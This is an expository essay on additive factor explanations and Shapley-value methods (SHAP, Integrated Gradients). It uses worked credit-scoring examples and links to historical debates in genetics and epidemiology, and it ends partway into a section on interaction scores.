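# Additive factor explanations and models that rely on interactions, with evidence from credit scoring

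## What does it mean to say a result is 50 percent due to one factor?

An additive factor explanation lists the factors behind a decision and gives each a share, so that the shares add up to the whole. People meet such explanations most often in consumer credit. FICO (2026), the company behind the credit scores that most large US lenders use, tells consumers that about 35 percent of a score depends on payment history, 30 percent on amounts owed, 15 percent on the length of the credit history, and 10 percent each on the mix of credit types and on new credit. US law also requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit. Lists like these are easy to read and act on, but their accuracy depends on the kind of model behind the decision.

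Here, a model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into a number. In credit scoring, the case is an applicant, and the number is a prediction of how likely that person is to default, or stop repaying. Each fact is called a feature, or factor. Examples include the number of recent missed payments and credit utilization, which is the share of available credit the applicant is already using.

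Lenders have traditionally relied on scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. A scorecard is a familiar example of an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The utilization term shows how utilization affected a score, and nothing else in the application changes that term. The terms may be curves. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the research nonprofit FinRegLab developed in discussions with large banks, gives the example of borrowers with average utilization, who may be safer than both people who hardly use their credit and people who have nearly used it up. An additive model can represent this pattern with a U-shaped term, because the term still depends only on utilization.

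Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment on a revolving account, such as a credit card. The missed payment may be a much weaker sign of default if the borrower rarely uses the card than if they use it often. A fixed number of points for a missed payment cannot express this difference. The number has to vary with card use, so the missed payment no longer has a term of its own.

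Lenders knew about such patterns long before machine learning and handled some of them by building separate scorecards for groups such as people with a past bankruptcy or very little credit history. Each scorecard is additive, but the system as a whole isn't, because the same missed payment can lower scores more in one group than in another. Most of these systems have fewer than a dozen segments, according to FinRegLab. Machine-learning methods search for useful combinations automatically and can build hundreds of them into one model.

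### Three models with the same total

Suppose an applicant has high credit utilization and a recent missed payment, which together add 60 points to her risk score compared with an applicant who has neither. (Higher scores mean more risk here, unlike in FICO scores.) How many of the 60 points are due to utilization?

There are two natural ways to measure the share due to high utilization. The first is to start from the applicant with a clean record, give her high utilization and nothing else, and divide the points this adds by 60. We can call the result the alone share. The second is to start from the applicant as she is, take away the high utilization, and divide the drop in points by 60. This gives the removal share. Both are sensible readings of "due to", and people switch between them in conversation without noticing.

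Three models could make the same predictions for this applicant and for one with neither factor, but different predictions for applicants with only one. In model 1, each factor alone adds 10 points, so most of the increase comes from having both. In model 2, each alone adds 30. In model 3, each alone adds 60, as it would if the lender treated either factor as full proof of trouble and gave no further weight to the other.

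| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from either factor alone | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Points from both together | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Points lost when either one is removed | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Alone share of each factor | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| Alone shares, total | 33% | 100% | 200% |
| Removal share of each factor | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| Removal shares, total | 167% | 100% | 0% |

If the two factors add *a* and *b* alone and *T* together, the interaction is *I* = *T* − *a* − *b*, the part of the total that the separate effects leave over. It is 40 points in model 1, zero in model 2 and −60 in model 3. The alone shares total (*a* + *b*)/*T* = 1 − *I*/*T*. Removing one factor takes away both its own effect and the interaction, so the removal shares total 1 + *I*/*T*. The two totals always average 100 percent because the alone measure omits the interaction and the removal measure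 counts it twice. They are equal only when *I* is zero.

In model 2, "50 percent due to utilization" has one clear meaning, because adding utilization raises the result by the same amount that removing it would lower it. In the other two models, the phrase has no settled meaning until someone chooses how to measure utilization's contribution.

If the shares must total 100 percent, any rule that treats the two factors alike gives each of them 30 of the 60 points in all three models. Shapley values, the most common method for explaining machine-learning predictions, do this. The explanation is then "50 percent utilization, 50 percent missed payment" for every model, even though the models differ in a way that may matter a good deal to the applicant. If she pays down her cards and changes nothing else, she gains 50 points under model 1, 30 under model 2 and none under model 3.

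Shares are therefore well defined only when the model is additive, and even then they depend on which applicant or population serves as the comparison. The 60 points above are measured against someone with neither mark. If the comparison were someone who had also missed a payment, the missed payment would account for none of the difference.

### The answer depends on the scale

Additivity also depends on the output's units. For example, default rates might be 1 percent among borrowers with neither of two factors, 2 percent with factor A only, 3 percent with factor B only, and 6 percent with both. In percentage points, A alone adds 1, B alone adds 2, and the two together add 5, so the interaction is 2 points. A's share of the 5-point increase is 20 percent when it is added alone and 60 percent when it is removed from the pair. B's shares are 40 and 80 percent.

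The interaction disappears if we compare the same risks as ratios, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. A doubles the risk with or without B (1 to 2, 3 to 6), and B triples it with or without A. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition (log 2 + log 3 = log 6), so the model is exactly additive on a logarithmic scale. A then gets 39 percent and B gets 61 percent by either measure.

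This is common in credit scoring, where the standard traditional method, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The sum is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Such a model can be additive in log-odds and still show interactions in the probabilities lenders use to price loans.

Changing the scale makes it possible to assign shares in some models but not in others. If the clean applicant in model 1 starts from 2.5 points, the four scores are 2.5, 12.5, 12.5 and 62.5. Each factor multiplies the score by five, so taking logarithms makes the model additive. Rescaling doesn't help with model 3, where either factor alone produces the full effect. On any scale that keeps higher risks above lower ones, each factor will get 100 percent by itself and the other will add nothing. Rescaling also fails when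 a factor raises the risk of some applicants and lowers that of others, because stretching the scale can't turn a rise into a fall.

When several scales are available, the choice has to depend on the purpose. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, trace how epidemiologists debated this choice in the 1970s and 1980s. A statistical interaction is only a departure from whatever form the analyst chose for the regression. In public health, the consequences of a decision depend on the number of cases it causes or prevents, which favors measuring effects as differences in risk. A lender that loses the same sum on every default has a similar reason to measure effects in percentage points, whatever scale its model uses internally.

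The applicant may care about a still cruder scale with two values, approved and refused. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 40 risk points or more. Under model 2, the additive one, neither factor alone leads to refusal but both together do, so removing either gets the applicant the loan. Each factor's alone share of the refusal is therefore zero, and its removal share is 100 percent. The cut-off creates an interaction in the decision although the score is additive, so even a lender with an old-fashioned scorecard can't say without further explanation what percentage of a refusal was due to one factor.

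### An old argument in genetics and epidemiology

Biologists argued over the same arithmetic in the 1930s, in the debate about nature and nurture. R. A. Fisher had created the analysis of variance, which divides the spread of a trait across a population into a part associated with one factor, a part associated with another, and a remainder for interaction. In 1933 the biologist Lancelot Hogben wrote to ask him what the division meant. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) reprints parts of the letters. If 90 percent of the variance is due to heredity, Hogben asked, would the variance fall by 10 percent in a uniform environment, or by 90 percent if all genetic differences vanished? His question is close to the choice between the alone and the removal measure. Fisher replied that the two statements were equivalent as long as each genotype had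 an equal chance of encountering each environment.

Hogben used fruit flies to question how much of the variation in a trait can be attributed to environment. At 15°C one strain had 189 facets in its eyes and another had 52; at 25°C the counts were 74 and 25. With equal numbers of each strain at each temperature, the variance is about 3,906. Keeping every fly at 15°C removes all environmental difference but raises the variance to 4,692, while keeping them all at 25°C lowers it to 600. The apparent contribution of environment therefore depends on which temperature is chosen. Fisher replied that many interactions become additive, or nearly so, in "a more appropriate metric". He had a point here, because the gap between the strains shrinks from 137 facets to 49 as the temperature rises, while the ratio only falls from 3.6 to 3.0. But a better metric doesn't answer Hogben's question for someone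 who has a reason to care about the number of facets.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic statement of the problem in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). He uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, measuring how much mortar and how much brick went into the wall says nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual outcome. The analysis of variance seems to get around this by analyzing deviations from the population average instead. He called this a local analysis because the result depends on which genotypes and environments are common in that population.

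The three credit models show what "local" means. Let *q* be the proportion of applicants with a recent missed payment, and suppose that high utilization is equally common among applicants with and without one. On average, high utilization adds 10 + 40*q* points in model 1, 30 points in model 2, and 60 − 60*q* points in model 3. If a tenth of applicants have missed a payment, the averages are 14, 30 and 54. If half have, all three averages are 30, and a lender who looked only at averages could not tell the models apart. Only the additive model, model 2, gives the same average whatever the mix of applicants. Lewontin made this exception too, saying that the makeup of the population becomes irrelevant under perfect additivity.

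Pearce and Greenland give a two-person example in which averages completely hide the interactions within individuals. One person falls ill if exposed to either of two agents, and the other only if exposed to both. Across the pair, each agent alone produces one case and the two together produce two, so the averages look additive although neither person responds additively.

Lewontin also reviewed the usual excuses for assuming additivity. The most relevant to the later evidence is that the analyst looked for interaction and found little. He thought this was often an artifact, because a population confined to a narrow range of conditions will usually show much less interaction than exists over the whole range. Instead of variance shares, he wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He considered such a table impossible to get for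 complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. A lender, however, can run any combination of inputs through its credit model and record the result, so the complete table is available in principle, and reporting shares is a choice about how to summarize it.

Epidemiologists reached the same conclusion by counting cases. In 1976, Kenneth Rothman proposed that disease results from sufficient causes, each a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable. A case that arises from one of these sets would not have occurred if any condition in the set had been missing. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the consequence with invented rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who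 only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the last group had not smoked, its rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 percent. If it had not drunk, its rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent, which brings the total to 142 percent.

The attributable fraction, as epidemiologists call this figure, is a removal share, except that it divides by all the cases and not only by those above the background rate. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only drinking, and 6 needed both. Those 6 count toward smoking and toward alcohol, quite properly, since giving up either would have prevented them. A case that needs five conditions counts five times. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has "no upper limit". (Because the rates happen to multiply, logarithms would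 give smoking 56 percent and alcohol 44. But hospitals treat cases.)

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left too little room for that figure. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, whether or not the 40 percent was right, because it assumes that each case has a single cause. Krieger describes the same mistake in how people read a famous table of cancer causes that Richard Doll and Richard Peto prepared for the US government in 1981. Its best estimates added up to 97 percent, and readers took them for parts of a whole. When Peto republished nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

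If each attributable fraction measures the share of cases that would go away without a given exposure, the fractions will overlap whenever exposures work together. Forcing them to total 100 percent means that at least one of them no longer measures that share. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* still describes a debate about whether the fractions from a single model may total more than 100 percent, though there is little to debate about the arithmetic.

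### What a share could still summarize

Shares can still be useful, because a number that loses information may be the right summary for some purposes. Even Lewontin accepted the analysis of variance as a way to predict how fast selection could change a population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that it makes no sense to credit a single outcome to one of two interacting causes, but that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Northcott objects that the analysis of variance measures this responsibility poorly.

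FICO's percentages are easiest to defend on these terms. The same leaflet warns that how much any factor matters depends on the rest of a person's credit report, and that applying for new credit can matter more for someone with few accounts or a short history. The 35 percent for payment history can therefore be a rough statement about scores in general, but not a fact about a particular reader's score. It is probably good enough as a guide to which habits matter most.

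Another defense of attributable fractions is that each one can be used to estimate the effect of a specific change. Krieger objects to the 100 percent total but wants to keep the fractions for this use. Her example is a study of New York City, which estimated that a $15 minimum wage would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That estimate doesn't require dividing the deaths among causes. The credit equivalent would be the number of points this applicant would gain by paying down her cards, though the gains from different steps may not add up.

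A share is a useful summary only if it describes something we can state without mentioning shares, such as the effect of a particular change for a particular applicant, or the average of such effects over a stated population. Either way, it needs a reference and a scale. These choices will matter little if the interactions are small, and one set of shares can then serve several purposes. If the interactions are large, a share calculated to answer one question will mislead a reader who has another in mind.

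A more modest explanation would rank the factors without giving percentages, since an applicant may only need to know which factor hurt most. With two factors, the alone and removal measures always give the same ranking. In the example with risks of 1, 2, 3 and 6 percent, B ranks above A by both measures and also in logarithms. With three factors, the rankings can differ. Suppose a recent application for new credit adds 20 points regardless of the other factors, while high utilization and a missed payment add nothing separately and 60 points together. By the alone measure, the new application is the only factor that matters. By the removal measure, it ranks last, with 20 points against 60 for each of the others. A lender that could name only one reason would have to choose which measure to use.

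This arithmetic leads to two objections to the demand for additive explanations. The first is that such explanations misdescribe the model, because they report separate contributions where the model responds to combinations of factors. The second is that the demand pushes institutions toward simpler and less accurate models, since a lender that must assign each factor a share has a reason to build a model that shares can describe. Addressing the first problem can worsen the second to some extent, because a lender that gives up interactions makes its explanations truer but may make its predictions less accurate. The seriousness of the misdescription depends on how much trained models rely on interactions. The objection about simpler models needs evidence that lenders have avoided more complex models because of the demand, and that they are worse off as a result.

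## How do Shapley values turn any prediction into shares?

In all three credit models above, high utilization and a missed payment together add 60 points, and the average of each factor's alone share and removal share is 50 percent. The Shapley value extends this averaging to any number of factors. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which members must divide earnings that depend on who belongs to the group. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

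A player's marginal worth is the amount the group gains when that player joins. Paying each player what the group would lose without them can require more money than the group earns. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an extreme case in *The Shapley Value*: a group that earns 1 if everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. The group loses the full 1 if any player leaves, so every player would be owed the full 1. Model 1 has a milder version of the problem. Removing either factor takes off 50 points, so the two factors together would be owed 100, but there are only 60 to share.

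Shapley's solution was to average over the orders in which players could join. For a credit score, put the factors in some order, add them one at a time to the reference applicant, and note how much the score rises at each step. Then do the same for every other order. A factor's Shapley value is its average rise. If *v*(*S*) is the rise in the score when only the factors in the set *S* are present, and there are *n* factors, the value of factor *i* is

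φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], summed over all *n*! orders,

where *S* is the set of factors that come before *i* in the order. Many orders share the same *S*, so the sum can also run over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], summed over all sets *S* without *i*.

The factorials count the orders in which the members of *S* come first, then *i*, then everything else. With two factors there are only two orders, so the calculation is short.

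| Points added by high utilization | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it comes first | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| When it comes second | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The missed payment gets 30 by the same arithmetic.

### The four conditions

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. Writing *N* for the set of all factors, the usual list is:

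- Efficiency: the values add up to the total, so Σφᵢ = *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: two factors that always add the same amount get the same value. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: a factor that never adds anything gets nothing. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two scores *v* and *w*, each factor's value is the sum of its values in the two, so φᵢ(*v* + *w*) = φᵢ(*v*) + φᵢ(*w*).

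The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because its version of efficiency also covers null players. Under that version, the shares of any set of factors that fully determines the score must add up to the whole total, so a factor outside the set gets nothing.

Efficiency and symmetry alone force the 30–30 split in the three models. Linearity matters when the factors differ. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that without linearity, other rules satisfy the remaining conditions. For example, a rule could give null factors nothing and divide the total equally among the rest, so that a factor worth 1 point gets as much as a factor worth 59. Linearity rules this out, but it is hard to defend as a requirement of fairness, and Kumar and colleagues quote a game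 theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient". It is convenient for gradient-boosted trees, whose output is a sum of many small trees, because the values for the whole model are the sums of the values for the trees.

Statisticians were using the formula decades ago to divide the variance that a regression explains among its predictors, the kind of division Hogben had questioned in the 1930s. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought it into wide use in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP treats the features as players and a single prediction as the payoff. For a model *f* and an applicant *x*, it gives

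*f*(*x*) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

This equation holds for any model, however complex. The terms add up for this one applicant, but they can all change for the next.

### Where the interaction goes

A second form of the formula explains why the three models get the same answer. Any score can be broken into contributions from single factors, pairs, triples and so on, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use them to explain changes in a model's output. The dividend of a group *u* is what the group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it:

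*d*(*u*) = Σ (−1)^(|*u*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *u*.

For a single factor this is the effect it has alone. For a pair it is *v*({*i*, *j*}) − *v*({*i*}) − *v*({*j*}), which is the interaction *I* of the previous section. All the dividends together add up to the total, and the Shapley value of a factor is

φᵢ = Σ *d*(*u*)/|*u*|, summed over all groups *u* that contain *i*.

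Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its group. Because they are linear, each dividend can be considered separately. A dividend appears only when the last member of its group is added, and that member is credited with all of it. Across all possible orders, every member is last equally often, so averaging over the orders gives them equal shares.

Utilization therefore gets 10 + 40/2 = 30 in model 1, 30 + 0 = 30 in model 2, and 60 − 60/2 = 30 in model 3. The interaction is split equally because Shapley values average over the orders in which the factors can be added, so the equal split isn't evidence of how the model treats the two factors.

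Splitting an interaction's points equally has a larger effect when more factors take part. In an earlier example, a recent credit application added 20 points by itself, while high utilization and a missed payment added 60 together and nothing separately. The three Shapley values are 20, 30 and 30, so the application ranks last, as it does by the removal measure. If the 60 points instead required four factors together, each of the four would get 15, and the application would rank first with 20. Yet removing the application would help the applicant least, lowering the score by 20 points, while removing any one of the four would lower it by 60.

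### What stands in for an absent factor

So far, "absent" has meant that the factor takes the value it has for a clean applicant. A model can't usually run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what fills the gap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three standard choices:

- A single reference *r*: the absent features take their values from one chosen applicant, and the model runs once on the mixture of *x* and *r*.
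- A reference population: the absent features take their values from many applicants in turn, and *v*(*S*) uses the average output.
- Conditioning: *v*(*S*) uses the model's average output among applicants who share the known features of *x*, or E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]. What is known about an applicant then affects the likely values of everything else.

Changing from a single reference to a population is enough to break the tie between the three models. Suppose half of all applicants have high utilization and a tenth have missed a payment, with no correlation between the two. The values for the applicant with both marks become:

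| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points in the population | 8 | 18 | 33 |
| Her points above the average | 52 | 42 | 27 |
| Value of high utilization | 16 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Value of the missed payment | 36 | 27 | 13.5 |

In models 1 and 2, the missed payment now gets about two thirds of the total, mainly because it is rarer and so sets her further apart from the average applicant. Neither she nor the models have changed. The new values are no better at predicting what she would gain by paying down her cards, which is still 50, 30 or 0 points.

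Conditioning can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, if that feature helps to predict one that it does. Some researchers want this because it may expose a proxy, such as a neighborhood that stands in for race. Others find it paradoxical to give weight to an input that has no effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional values depend on how many versions of a feature are in the list. Suppose both marks are rare, so that the average applicant is nearly clean, and the lender's data include an exact copy of the missed-payment feature. Under model 1, the value of utilization rises from about 30 to 37, and each copy of the missed payment gets about 12. Under model 3, the value of utilization falls to 20. It stays at 30 only in the additive model.

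The alternative is to fill in values without regard to correlation, which creates applicants who can't exist. If a model uses a card's balance, its limit and the ratio of the two, a filled-in applicant may have a balance of $500, a limit of $1,000 and a utilization of 90 percent. The model's output is close to arbitrary because no such case appeared in its training data, but it still enters the average. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP generates, which made the explanations look fair.

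When features are independent, conditioning and a reference population give the same values. Credit features are rarely independent, so there is no neutral choice.

### Integrated Gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, which makes another approach possible. Instead of switching features from absent to present one at a time, one can move them all together in tiny steps from the reference to the applicant. At each step, the slope of the output with respect to a feature, multiplied by the feature's small change, gives its contribution. Integrated Gradients adds these up along the straight line from *r* to *x*:

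*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)) d*t*.

Integrated Gradients produces attributions that add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), and if the model is additive, each one is exactly the change in that feature's own term (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025, *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*). *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) supplied the mathematics by extending the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter individually. Integrated Gradients applies this result by treating every tiny step of every feature as a player. The method doesn't suit tree models, because their output changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

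Integrated Gradients, the continuous version, can give different shares from the ordinary Shapley formula even when both use the same single reference. Take *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and move both inputs together from 0 to 1. When both equal *t*, the slope for each feature is *t*, which integrates to 1/2, so each feature gets half the increase under either method. For *f* = *x*₁² × *x*₂, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to *x*₁ and 1/3 to *x*₂. Shapley's formula still gives 1/2 to each because it uses only the values of *f* where each input is 0 or 1, and the two functions are identical there.

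Belahcen and Mussard think a feature's share should depend on the path along which the features change. Their example is a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. If the interaction between the two takes effect only after the applicant opens an account, they argue, the account should get more than half of the interaction's effect. On German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, their path-sensitive method changes the ranking of features in 12.3 percent of cases. The new rankings aren't obviously better. An applicant either has a checking account or doesn't, so for such features the method has to interpolate between the model's outputs at the two values. Even when features do vary smoothly, few people improve all of them at the same rate.

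### Do the values measure importance?

Kumar and colleagues argue that these methods solve a problem few people have. In one of their examples, a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the features are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. They consider this uninformative because one value is much larger than the others.

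The equal split is more defensible than they suggest. Setting any of the three features to its average would reduce the output to zero, and doubling any of them would double it, so the features matter equally by either test. But raising a feature by one unit adds 20, 10 or 2 to the output, depending on the feature. A person who can change her inputs only by small fixed amounts has good reason to want a different ranking.

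Their example about action is harder to answer. A model has one input, *x*, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and its output is 2 − (*x* − 1)². The average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets 2, so the Shapley value of her only feature is +2. She might conclude that raising *x* would help her further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change would lower the output. The Shapley value gives the feature's exact share of the difference from the average, but it doesn't show which way to move *x*. With only one input, the model has no interactions, and the same thing could happen with the U-shaped utilization curve of an additive credit model.

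*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for features that are logically irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. As an example of the first case, suppose a lender refuses anyone with high utilization or a missed payment, and all four combinations are equally common, so three quarters of applicants are refused. For an applicant with high utilization and a clean payment record, utilization alone guarantees refusal. Her Shapley values for the chance of refusal are +3/8 for utilization and −1/8 for the clean record. The record gets −1/8 because it would lower the chance of refusal if her utilization were unknown, although it makes no difference once her utilization is known.

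*Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that Shapley values, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all give weight to variables that have no statistical association with the outcome. A model may use such a variable to cancel noise in another one. The objection is weaker if the purpose is to describe the model, which does use the variable, but serious if people read the weights as a guide to what makes borrowers default.

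A feature's Shapley value measures how much the expected output moves, on average, when that feature is revealed, if the applicant's features are revealed in random order from a given reference. This is a sensible thing to want to know when, for example, a fixed total has to be divided and there is no reason to prefer one order over another. But most readers have a different question. A refused applicant is more likely to wonder why she wasn't approved than why her score differs from an average that may not correspond to anyone. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use, and another that found no evidence that SHAP output helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

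### What attributions can't reveal

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average over the reference population, which is Shapley's efficiency property. They proved that if the class of possible models is rich enough, someone who sees only the attributions can do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves near a particular applicant, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the output.

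Two one-factor models show how this happens. Suppose risk depends only on utilization, and applicants' utilization is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. In the first model, risk peaks at 60 percent utilization. The second is its mirror image and peaks at 40. An applicant at exactly 50 percent gets the same score from both, and the average score over all applicants is also the same. Any complete method must therefore give her utilization the same number in both. But paying down a little of her debt lowers her risk in the first model and raises it in the second, so any rule for predicting that effect from the number alone will be right for one model and wrong for the other.

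The proof assumes that the model class includes functions flexible enough to bend either way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the reference population includes people far enough from her for that compensation to affect the average. Under these conditions, there is always a pair of models that the attributions can't distinguish. Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show how often such pairs occur among models that lenders train on real data.

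The result shows that a certain kind of inference fails for methods that are both complete and linear. Later papers have sometimes overstated it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both.

Restricting the models makes some inferences possible. In a linear model, the attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ). Anyone who knows that distance can calculate the weight, and so the effect of any change, unless the distance is zero. A monotone constraint, under which raising utilization may never lower the predicted risk, excludes the mirror-image pair and so determines the direction of the effect, but not its size. The three two-factor models are all monotone and have identical attributions, but their effects differ.

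The other remedy is to test the change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the task is clearly defined, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than elaborate attribution methods. For the applicant with two marks, one extra run with her utilization lowered and the missed payment left in place shows exactly how the model's output would change. Anyone who can run the model seems to have little reason to infer this from a Shapley value instead. Mainly, people are tempted to do so when they receive the list and have no access to the model.

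*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies to some very simple functions. When even one group of features is correlated, attributions to single features fail for these functions, but attributions to groups of features can succeed.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

Another objection is that two models may make the same decision about someone and have quite different attributions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested how often this happens on 24 public datasets, including several from finance. The study trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on each dataset, with three random seeds, for 360 models in all. It then compared the models' SHAP feature rankings on the test cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68 percent of the total. A correlation of 1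 means that two models rank the features identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree models | 0.68 |
| A tree model and logistic regression | 0.42 |

Of 93,510 comparisons, 35 percent had a correlation below 0.5. At least one of the top three features differed in 77 percent of the pairs checked. For criminal defendants whom both a tree model and a logistic regression rated high-risk, the leading factor was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the logistic regression.

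These large differences would probably surprise someone who thinks of an explanation as a fact about the person. But the models were less alike than the study suggests. They gave the same labels, but SHAP explains scores, so two models could put a defendant at 51 and 95 percent and still count as agreeing. Average accuracy was about 82 percent for the trees and about 79 percent for logistic regression. The study also computed the values with different algorithms, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Kumar and colleagues classify the first as conditional and the second as filling in absent features without regard to correlation, so part of the gap may come from the choice of reference. When Thackshanaramana used a single method, LIME, on both types of model in five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME approximating every model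 with a linear one, which may also be true.

A further experiment did not establish that model type was the whole cause. On identical data, two XGBoost models (a popular kind of gradient-boosted trees) with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But XGBoost does no random sampling on its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. Neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55 with each other, hardly more than their average of 0.51 with trees.

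Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between trees and linear models to interactions, and offers a theorem that the gap would vanish if the true pattern in the data were additive. The theorem can't be right as stated, because trees can fit a U-shaped effect of utilization and plain logistic regression can't, so their attributions would differ even without interactions. The study is good evidence that the type of model affects the explanation, but it doesn't measure how far trained models rely on interactions.

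Retraining can also change the list. Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and they trace the problem to correlated features. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, with little difference in accuracy, so no single ranking can match both. The researchers stress that SHAP computes the right values for each model.

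For a refused applicant, that is a fairly good reply to the whole objection. One particular model scored her, and an explanation of its output isn't wrong just because another model would have had a different one. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. The average is a more stable guide to which features carry information about default, but it explains her refusal less well than the attributions from the model that scored her, because the lender used only that model to decide.

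## Can interactions be put back into an explanation?

Shapley values give high utilization and the missed payment 30 points each in all three credit models. Reporting the interaction as well, which is +40, 0 and −60 points, is enough to tell the models apart. If *f*(AB) is the score with both marks, *f*(A) and *f*(B) are the scores with only one, and *f*(none) is the clean applicant's score, the interaction is

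*f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(none).

Mathematicians call this a discrete derivative. It is the effect of high utilization on someone who has missed a payment, *f*(AB) − *f*(B), minus its effect on someone who hasn't, *f*(A) − *f*(none). An explanation that includes it has three entries:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed payment | 10 | 30 | 60 |
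| Both together, on top of the separate effects | +40 | 0 | −60 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The entries still add up to 60, and the applicant can now work out what she would gain by paying down her cards. Paying them down removes the utilization entry and the joint entry, which gives 50, 30 and 0 points.

With two factors and a clean applicant as the reference, this explanation is complete. A third factor complicates the explanation because the interaction between the other two may depend on it. For example, utilization and a missed payment might reinforce each other only for people with short credit histories. A single number for the pair must then be some kind of average, and researchers have proposed several ways to compute it.

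### Four rules for scoring groups

Let *T* be the set of other factors already present. The discrete derivative for factors *i* and *j* in that context is

Δᵢⱼ(*T*) = *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*T*).

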